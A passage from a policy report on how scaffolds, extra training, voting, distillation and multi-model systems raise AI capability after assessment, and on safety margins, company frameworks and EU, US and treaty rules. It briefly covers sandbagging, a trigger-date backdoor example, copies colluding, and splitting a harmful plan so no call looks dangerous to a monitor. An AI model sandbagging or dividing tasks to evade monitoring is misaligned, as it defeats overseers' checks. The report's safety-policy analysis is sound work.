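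A moderately unreliable model is therefore only a little more expensive, but the cost climbs steeply as its accuracy falls towards 50%. A model could succeed with lower accuracy if its wrong answers split the vote, but the right answer would still have to be the most common one. Voting can make a system very reliable at steps the model usually gets right but can't help with those it usually gets wrong, which seems the clearest sense in which the underlying model sets a ceiling. Raising the model's accuracy on those steps takes better information, a way to check answers or further training.

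### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts reached the right answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up when $k$ was large enough. On this view, the training mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs. By contrast, *ProRL* (2025) reports that after much longer training than usual, a model could solve some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it made.

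Part of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to show that a model can't do something. A model that fails 1,000 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%, so a task that looks newly solvable may only have become much easier. Lucky guesses can cause the opposite mistake. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. A pretrained model may therefore seem to catch up partly by luck, and a fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

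Both findings could also be right about different tasks. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row and a pretrained model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so any realistic test would show no successes. If training on easier problems raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would solve the whole problem 35% of the time. That ability would be new for all practical purposes, even though the pretrained model could already do each step some of the time.

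Training can also bring in information from outside the model. In an experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, a small model was trained to solve coding puzzles using a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had run the solutions and removed the ones that failed. The check accounts for more than half of the rise to 38.2%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses this kind of check at every step, which makes it less plausible that the resulting ability must always have been present in the pretrained weights.

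Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that reinforcement learning works better on models with lower pretraining loss. This supports Pachocki's view that pretraining is the main source of ability, but it is also consistent with reinforcement learning adding ability of its own, and doing so faster when it starts from a better model.

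If Yue and colleagues are right, an assessor could estimate what later reinforcement learning will bring out of a certified model by having the model attempt each task a very large number of times and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the *ProRL* result is typical of long training runs, that estimate would be too low. The method would work only for tasks whose answers can be checked reliably.

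### How gains combine

A customer can add tools, a better scaffold and a larger budget to the same model, so an assessor needs to know their combined effect. Multiplying the gains that researchers report for each one will usually overestimate it.

The simplest reason is that different methods can fix the same failures. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks, and a search tool and repeated attempts would each fix half of its failures. Either method alone raises the score from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two factors predicts a score of 112.5%, which is impossible. If both methods fix the same failures, the combined score is still 75%. If they fix failures independently of each other, it is 87.5%.

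AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is a real example. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with 1 billion parameters. The model solved 6.7% of problems before the additions, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2% after each one. Three of the six techniques slightly lowered the score, although such small drops may be chance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all six together improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by about 6. Assuming a gain of 5 for each technique, which is modest in their survey, and multiplying the gains would have predicted a factor of $5^6$, or more than 15,000.

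The gain from the same addition can also vary widely between tasks. Adding a majority vote to Minerva raised its estimated gain on a set of university course problems from 67 to 2,400, but at most slightly more than doubled it on the two easier benchmarks. These figures come from the same fitted lines as Minerva's other implausible estimates, so the 2,400 is unreliable. But the contrast suggests that no single estimate of the gain from majority voting would hold across tasks.

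Enhancements can even interfere with those that developers have already trained into a model. Worked examples contributed to Medprompt's success with GPT-4, but they lowered o1-preview's score.

Some enhancements produce larger gains together than they do separately. A web browser was of little use to early models until developers fine-tuned them to operate it, and a larger token budget helps most when the scaffold can compact a long history. Measuring each of these changes separately would have shown small gains and missed the large combined one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the total effect of combining enhancements is unclear. To measure it, an assessor probably has to build and test the combined system.

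### Systems of several models

A system can also exceed the ability of its underlying model by using other models, most directly by calling a stronger one. A small certified model could read a user's request, pass the difficult part to a more capable model and return the answer. The small model's assessed level would then be almost irrelevant to what the system can do. Google's AI co-mathematician does something similar when it calls Deep Think. A limit on each model constrains such a system only if it covers every model the system can call, including those run by other companies or in other countries.

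A developer can also transfer some of a stronger model's ability in advance, through distillation. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT in many fields, a gain equivalent to using about 10 times its training compute, although the fine-tuning took only about 2.5% as much compute as the original training. They point out that distillation can't improve the most capable models, because it requires a better model as the teacher. If a cap held for every developer, distillation could bring weaker models closer to the cap but not past it, because there would be no teacher model above the cap.

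The other way is to run many copies of a model that is within the limit. MAKER needed at least three replies for each of its 1,048,575 moves, or more than 3 million calls, and no call did anything harder than move one disk. Meyerson and colleagues present this as an alternative to building more capable models and argue that it could be safer. Each call has a narrow purpose and contains little of the whole task, which makes it easier to monitor and gives the copies less opportunity to collude. That may be true if the people running the system want it to be safe, but someone with a harmful plan could divide it in the same way so that no single call would look dangerous.

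Copies of a model can divide up the work and correct one another's slips, but they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between attempts or mixing different models, as Land's puzzle solver does, to make the errors less alike. A combination of models may therefore do things that no model in it does alone, even if all of them are below the threshold.

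### Evidence for a practical ceiling

McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of old and new models provides the best evidence that fixed weights limit a system in practice. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller computation budgets than most of the later ones. On AISI's 32-step simulated network, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off within the tested range, after completing few of the steps. If more computation could make up for any weakness in a model, these older models should have kept improving.

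On all six benchmarks in the comparison, the newer models also solved tasks that the older ones had not solved even with the largest budget. On the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer models' advantage was significantly larger on harder tasks, where a ceiling should matter most. METR's small gain from improving its scaffold for an already well-trained GPT-4 is also consistent with the underlying model setting a ceiling.

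This evidence has some weaknesses. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having levelled off if they estimate, from the end of its curve, that a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. They warn that a plateau may reflect their deliberately simple setup, and that the same model might have done better with other tools or scaffolds. If ARC Prize had tried only its standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score there could easily have been mistaken for the model's limit. On TerminalBench and the hacking exercises, not even the oldest models had levelled off, so those results show no ceiling.

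A plateau also applies only to the weights the assessor tested. It may be a reasonable guide for a closed model with no fine-tuning service, but it is much less reliable for a model whose weights anyone can download and train, as DeepSeek's results with V3-Base showed.

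## Safety margins and repeated assessment

An assessor who can't tell whether a model has reached its ceiling has to leave room for it to improve. A certificate stays true until the next assessment only if

$$A + G + E < D$$

Here $A$ is the assessed level, $G$ is the gain the assessor expects before the next assessment, $E$ is the measurement error and $D$ is the level at which the system becomes dangerous. The safety margin, $D - A$, must be larger than $G + E$. All four quantities must use the same scale, such as the success rate on one set of tasks.

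METR's results for GPT-4 can illustrate the condition, although METR did not design its tasks specifically to test dangerous abilities. Suppose that a success rate of 35% would be dangerous. An assessor who tests the June 2023 release records 30%. Adding the 8 points that METR later gained from its own improvements and an error of 6 points gives 44%, so the model fails. Another assessor tests only the pretrained model and records 5%. Adding the same 8 points and an error of 2 points gives 15%, so the model passes. But OpenAI's further training and METR's scaffold later produced a system that succeeded 38% of the time. The 8-point allowance was far too small for the pretrained model, though about right for the June release, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools.

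METR calculated its error ranges by resampling the tasks, so the ranges show how much the score might change with other tasks of the same kind. They leave out the chance that a better prompt or tool would have raised the score on the same day, and an assessor has to allow for that separately.

### An illustration in training compute

A cap on training compute needs the same condition in a different form, because a compute-equivalent gain multiplies the compute. If $C$ is the cap, $g$ is the gain from later enhancements and $D$ is now the training compute at which an unenhanced model would be dangerous, the condition is

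$$C \times g < D$$

Suppose $D$ is $10^{25}$ operations. If later enhancements were worth 5 times the training compute, the cap would have to be below $2 \times 10^{24}$, and if they were worth 20 times, below $5 \times 10^{23}$. A measurement error that could hide another factor of two would halve both figures.

Neither figure is suitable for an actual rule. Nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular number of operations, and a better training method would lower any such number. The factors of 5 and 20 come from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, and newer techniques could produce much larger or smaller gains on a dangerous task. The calculation does show that a cap depends strongly on the estimate of later gains, since two plausible estimates give caps that differ by a factor of four.

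### Reaching the enhanced level during the test

An assessor can reduce the gain expected after release by drawing out more of the model's capability beforehand. The testing rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 aim to do this by having evaluations approximate everything that the adversary under consideration could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They also match the test to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

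OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower and more expensive work, such as testing by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. A developer could build in a safety margin by setting the warning score low, but OpenAI does not specify how low it should be.

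METR's example protocol suggests adding a margin for whatever gain remains, because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights.

Testers also need to keep the tasks they use to improve a system separate from those they use for the final score. METR left some tasks out of its GPT-4 experiment because it had not done this.

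Joshua Clymer points out, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, that fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task may teach it the skill rather than reveal one it already had. Even GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt, but this would show little about what it could do before the training. The distinction matters less if the developer plans to release the model's weights, because an attacker could also teach it the skill.

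Fine-tuning on related tasks can also counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

A model trained on examples from people may still fall short of its best. Clymer notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that learned to copy those experts would give up a strategy that suits it. Reinforcement learning would let it find its own strategy, but people may struggle to grade a model that is better at the task than they are.

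### When a test team can stand in for an attacker

No assessment team can try everything that people will later do with a model, so a developer needs a reason to think its team tried hard enough. Clymer treats the team as a stand-in for the people the developer is worried about. If the team is at least as capable as those people, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such attackers, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

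A stand-in for a well-funded group is harder to find. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for help with developing new chemical and biological weapons. It describes the attackers as a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A developer would need to hire comparable specialists and give them enough time, and a hostile government could still outspend the developer.

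No test team can match the combined output of the research community, where thousands of people publish better ways to fine-tune and scaffold models. This may not matter at the time of a test, because the team can read the same papers as terrorists can. But the team can't use research that is published later. Clymer concludes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer therefore has to forecast how much the system will improve, or keep testing it.

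He suggests treating a deployment as a series of short periods. The developer would test the model under conditions slightly more favourable to an attacker than the current ones, and repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. Each result would then have to hold only until the next test.

### Hosted models and released weights

Repeated tests protect people only if the developer can act on the results, so Clymer's method requires the model to stay on secure servers. If a new scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict the model's tools, block certain requests or withdraw the model. Because every customer's system calls the developer's servers, these measures also affect systems that the developer has never seen. The developer then needs to estimate only the gain expected before the next test and during the time it needs to respond.

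A fixed schedule can still be too slow. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after V3, and a provider that tested every six months could have gone most of that time without measuring how the new training method affected its own models. Providers therefore need to watch for new methods and test early when an important one appears. Monitoring may also help. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, mainly, it says, to catch and contain misbehaving models. Providers could also use such records to learn that customers have found a much more capable way of using a model.

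If a developer releases a model's weights and repeats its tests a year later, it may find that new software has made the model dangerous. Governments could then prepare for attacks, and the developer could decide not to release its next model. But the developer can't withdraw the copies, so the original margin has to cover every gain for as long as anyone uses the weights. The same is true of a hosted model if its weights are stolen, which the developer might not notice, so the right margin for a hosted model also depends on how well its provider protects the weights.

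### Forecasting the gain

The other option is to forecast the gain. For SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast a gain of 10 times a year, with a range of 4 to 40. They argue that any assessment of the release or theft of a model's weights should include later enhancements. A yearly gain of $r$ times compounds to $r^t$ after $t$ years, which is the margin for tests $t$ years apart. The last column of the table applies the central estimate to the earlier example, in which the dangerous level was $10^{25}$ operations.

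| Time until the next assessment | Gain at 4 a year | Gain at 10 a year | Gain at 40 a year | Highest cap at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 1 year | 4 | 10 | 40 | $10^{24}$ |
| 2 years | 16 | 100 | 1,600 | $10^{23}$ |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by less than a factor of two over three months but by a factor of 100 over two years, so the forecast is nearly useless for released weights.

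Lifland and colleagues published the forecast before running their planned experiments because they wanted feedback. Their main conclusion was that the available data were insufficient, and they especially wanted to know how well different enhancements combine.

A yearly rate also averages out sudden jumps, such as the one from V3 to R1. An assessor who had allowed for a month of steady improvement would have set far too small a margin. It therefore seems sensible to base the margin on the largest recent jump from a single new method, and to use the average rate only as a minimum.

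### What the companies promise

Anthropic once promised a numerical margin in the first version of its policy, from September 2023. This was a "scaling buffer" of 6, meaning roughly that a model should remain below the next danger level even if the company scaled it up sixfold. The policy also called for tests every three months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a further commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

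Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in the October 2024 entry of its public change log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its most recent tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in steps or choosing the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It explained that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that these problems had created no more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval between assessments to six months so that testers would not have to rush elicitation.

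The three-day delay hardly matters. The buffer is a more serious problem, because the company had promised a margin that it did not know how to measure. Six was also near the bottom of the range of 5 to 30 that Davidson and colleagues gave for a single typical enhancement, so one good technique could have used up the whole buffer.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on judgement rather than a numerical margin. Anthropic could deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it publishes Risk Reports that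 explain its own reasoning.

Anthropic admits that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument. An argument can cover tools, scaffolds and likely improvements that a single number can't. But a developer that is eager to release a model may be too easily convinced by its own arguments, so outside review matters more than it did under the old policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

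The rewrite also weakened the commitment to act. Anthropic used to promise protections that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now presents the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and makes some of its own commitments conditional on other developers doing the same. The company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

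Anthropic has acted before a model crossed its threshold for automating AI research. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it found that the model was below this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to find that the model had crossed the threshold. This works like a safety margin, although nobody has quantified it.

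OpenAI has made a similar change. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) included forecasting among its methods and planned to test models whenever effective compute doubled. The April 2025 version contains no such interval and no numerical margin. In it, OpenAI says that it treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get from the model, and that it takes this uncertainty into account. This describes the problem accurately, but outsiders can't tell from it how large a margin OpenAI leaves.

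OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment for each frontier model OpenAI plans to release and for any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do. It also requires one for significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and for updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI makes nearly all of these changes itself. If a customer writes a much better scaffold, the only relevant promise is that OpenAI will follow developments in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

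A footnote creates another gap. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions that it fine-tunes or distils from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. That is reasonable for routine updates. But further training can add a lot of capability to existing weights, as it did with R1, and nobody can tell whether a new version is routine without testing it.

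OpenAI reassesses some updates. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports separate findings for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the company treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The July versions remained in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two different sets of weights shared the name GPT-5.6 Sol, and a certificate that gave only the name would not have shown which model it covered.

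OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra repeatedly before releasing it. The company first warned that the model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further tests. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because this finding covers the model used with tools, it is closer to an assessment of a deployed system than of the weights alone.

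In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. Two months later, after a second, much cheaper model had reached the Critical level, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

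Google DeepMind also began with fixed intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version dropped those figures but kept the alert threshold, a score set low enough to warn that a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. DeepMind also said it might test more often if progress made its buffer too small. This is in principle the condition at the start of this section, but DeepMind has not published values for the gain or the error.

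### Whether wide margins rule out useful models

A margin wide enough for uncertain future gains will also block many models that would never have done any harm. With yearly tests, the cap in the illustration falls to a tenth of the dangerous level under the central forecast and to a fortieth under the highest. Such a cap could block useful models like GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's example of high-volume work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software, and Terra costs half as much per token as its predecessor. But it also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so any cap at or below that level would prevent its release.

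Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to plan for. A margin that applied to every developer would avoid the problem. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders want common standards partly for this reason, and that they want the limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows. A margin could therefore start wide and shrink.

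When a model crosses the margin, the developer can be required to add safeguards rather than face a ban. This is how OpenAI could release Terra with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. Safeguards use compute, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. With this approach, the capability assessment only determines which safeguards the developer needs, and the public's safety depends on whether they work.

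Better testing can also narrow the margin, because thorough elicitation leaves less to be discovered later and more frequent tests shorten the period the margin has to cover. In the illustration, testing every three months instead of once a year raises the highest permissible cap from $10^{24}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A developer can also set separate margins for particular abilities, such as a wide one for biological weapons and none for bookkeeping. This is harder in cybersecurity, where the skills for repairing software overlap with those for attacking it.

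These replies work much better for hosted models than for released weights, which the developer can neither monitor nor recall. A developer that releases weights has to accept either a wide margin, which means a weaker model, or a larger risk that other people's work will take the model past the threshold. It could reduce the uncertainty by hosting the model for a year first, giving customers time to find better prompts and scaffolds, but this would reveal much less about the capabilities an attacker could add by training the weights.

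## How rules count changes made after assessment

A company that reassesses its own models can decide case by case whether a change matters, but a law has to define in advance which changes count and who is responsible for them. Most existing rules do this by measuring training compute, so they cover further training fairly well but mostly leave out prompts, tools, scaffolds and longer computation.

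### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems built with them. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is this capable once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations in total (European Commission, 2025). The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

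The training compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computation used to generate private training data, even for examples the developer discards. It leaves out the training of any larger model used as a teacher in distillation, so a small model can gain much of a stronger model's ability without the stronger model's training compute being added to its total. Computation that customers buy after release doesn't count because it isn't training. Adding tools or scaffolds doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold either.

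Once a model is over the threshold, the Commission expects its provider to keep assessing its risks throughout its life. The Commission considers it the same model whatever the provider does to it after the large pretraining run. If OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol came from one pretraining run, they would count as one model, and assessing only the first version would not be enough.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, adds some detail. Under its safety chapter, providers should use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and larger inference budgets where appropriate, and match what likely misusers could achieve. They should also leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment. They should update their report to the regulator when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further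 training, new tools or more inference-time compute. For their most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months. Of the rules in force, the code comes closest to covering every enhancement in this report, but it is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in another way.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, even if its compute is below the threshold. The Act's criteria include the tools a model has access to. A model that became dangerous through better tools could therefore come under the strict rules, but only after someone noticed and the Commission acted.

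The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in some of them it asked how providers monitor models already on the market.

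The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to regulating the system people use. A "substantial modification" is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. It triggers a new assessment, and if another company makes the change, that company takes over the provider's duties. A new scaffold or tool could qualify even if the weights stayed the same.

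However, the high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit, education and medical devices. A general research agent with a browser and a terminal would usually fall outside it, even if it could help someone build a weapon. The duties have also not begun. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

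### A fine-tune below the one-third line

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a model can improve through training that stays below that line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so a third is $10^{24}$. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reasoning training used $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 20% of the original. If another company had done this training on DeepSeek's pretrained weights,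 it would have stayed well under the line and built a model that solved twice as many competition mathematics problems as V3.

Nobody would have had to assess the systemic risk of the result, either. DeepSeek would have had no such duty for V3, whose training took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations, and adding R1's training brings the total only to about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$. The European Commission could still call the change significant, since the one-third figure is only an indication. Its summary for companies, the *General FAQ*, is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

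The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same amount of new text takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. But the fraction also makes the permitted fine-tune grow with the model. Someone modifying a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations could use almost $10^{26}$, nearly ten times the amount at which the EU presumes a new model to carry systemic risk.

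If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. R1's reasoning training used about 18 times that much. The same training could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how much the original developer had published.

In an April 2025 draft, the Commission proposed that a modifier should also take on the systemic-risk duties if it knew that the original training and the modification together exceeded $10^{25}$ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final section on modifiers omits this case. If a company uses $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations to modify a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$, the total passes the threshold, but the modification uses only 22% as many operations as the original training.

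Distillation can stay far below all of these figures. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, on about 4.3 billion tokens of R1's examples. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, three passes over that text would take

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 4.3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5.4 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. That is about a sixth of even the lowest EU figure, and the resulting model solved 70% of the AIME problems.

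### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) confirms that the operation count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A model pretrained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations therefore crosses the threshold if its developer adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning, even long after the first release.

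New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses almost the same definition. The definition, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts the original training run and any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear how this applies to a developer that modifies someone else's model. If a small company briefly fine-tunes an open model that already used $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the total is over the threshold, but it would be odd to say the company had trained a frontier model.

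The original version of New York's frontier AI law would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation to produce it cost more than $5 million, even if the smaller model's own training used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this clause, along with a requirement that the training had cost more than $100 million.

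Neither state counts scaffolds, tools or inference-time compute towards its threshold, but the duties that apply to models above the threshold may cover them indirectly. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A developer can hardly assess the risk from a model's use without considering the tools it is used with. Developers must also publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. But large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so the law largely leaves that judgement to them.

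California had considered a much broader rule in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. One version defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means. According to the California State Assembly's summary, this included fine-tuning the model, giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. A customer's new scaffold would have fitted that definition. The laws enacted instead mainly require companies to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes.

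### Proposed international limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would prohibit large training runs. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist today, and no government has adopted it. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits compute instead.

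| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval in advance, inspectors on site and only listed training methods |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ | Prohibited |

The draft treaty limits further training separately because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those copies, so the draft aims to limit how much people improve them. R1's reasoning training used six times the limit, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

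DeepSeek's distillation into Llama would have needed no approval. The draft also allows anyone to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days. At that speed, the distillation would take about four days, and a run at the limit for further training would take 73 days. The limit applies to each run, so several runs on the same weights might each stay below it unless the authority decided to add up their operations.

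The draft doesn't list prompting as a regulated method because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, and the same reasoning would exclude scaffolds and tools. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose to allow running existing models, since controls on inference would be more invasive, but they think such controls would become necessary if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They also warn that a discovery that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning could seriously endanger the agreement, because it might come with little warning. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well.

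Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on both training and inference, for example $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running a model. Under this proposal, a fine-tuned model's total includes the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data. A distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher, which closes the gap in the EU's count.

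His inference limit restricts the speed of computation, not the total spent on a task. The limit equals roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed, each performing about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If a model needs $10^{12}$ operations per token, AISI's largest test budget of 100 million tokens takes $10^{20}$ operations, and the limit would allow that many every second. It could restrain an enormous number of copies working together, or one extremely fast system, but it would not stop a customer from buying a much longer attempt at a hard task.

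Limits on further training are also harder to enforce than limits on pretraining, because inspectors must find smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including both of these. They expect that regulators could track new chips, because few factories make them, and control chips in monitored buildings. As the threshold falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones, and Scher and colleagues want to supervise clusters of 17 H100s. Informants and sales records could help, but small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

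The table compares how these rules treat each kind of change.

| Change | European Union | California and New York | Scher and colleagues' draft | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training by the original developer | Counted, with continuing duties above the threshold | Counted | Prohibited above $10^{23}$ for existing models | Added to the original total |
| Further training by someone else | Modifier usually responsible only above a third | Probably counted, but unclear who is responsible | Same limit for everyone | Added to the original total |
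| Distillation | Teacher's training left out | No separate rule | Only the new run counts | Teacher's training included |
| Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Outside the compute count, but in the Code of Practice | Outside the compute count | Not limited | Not counted |
| Longer computation | Outside the compute count, but in the Code of Practice | Outside the compute count | Not limited | Limited only by speed |

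### Approving changes in advance

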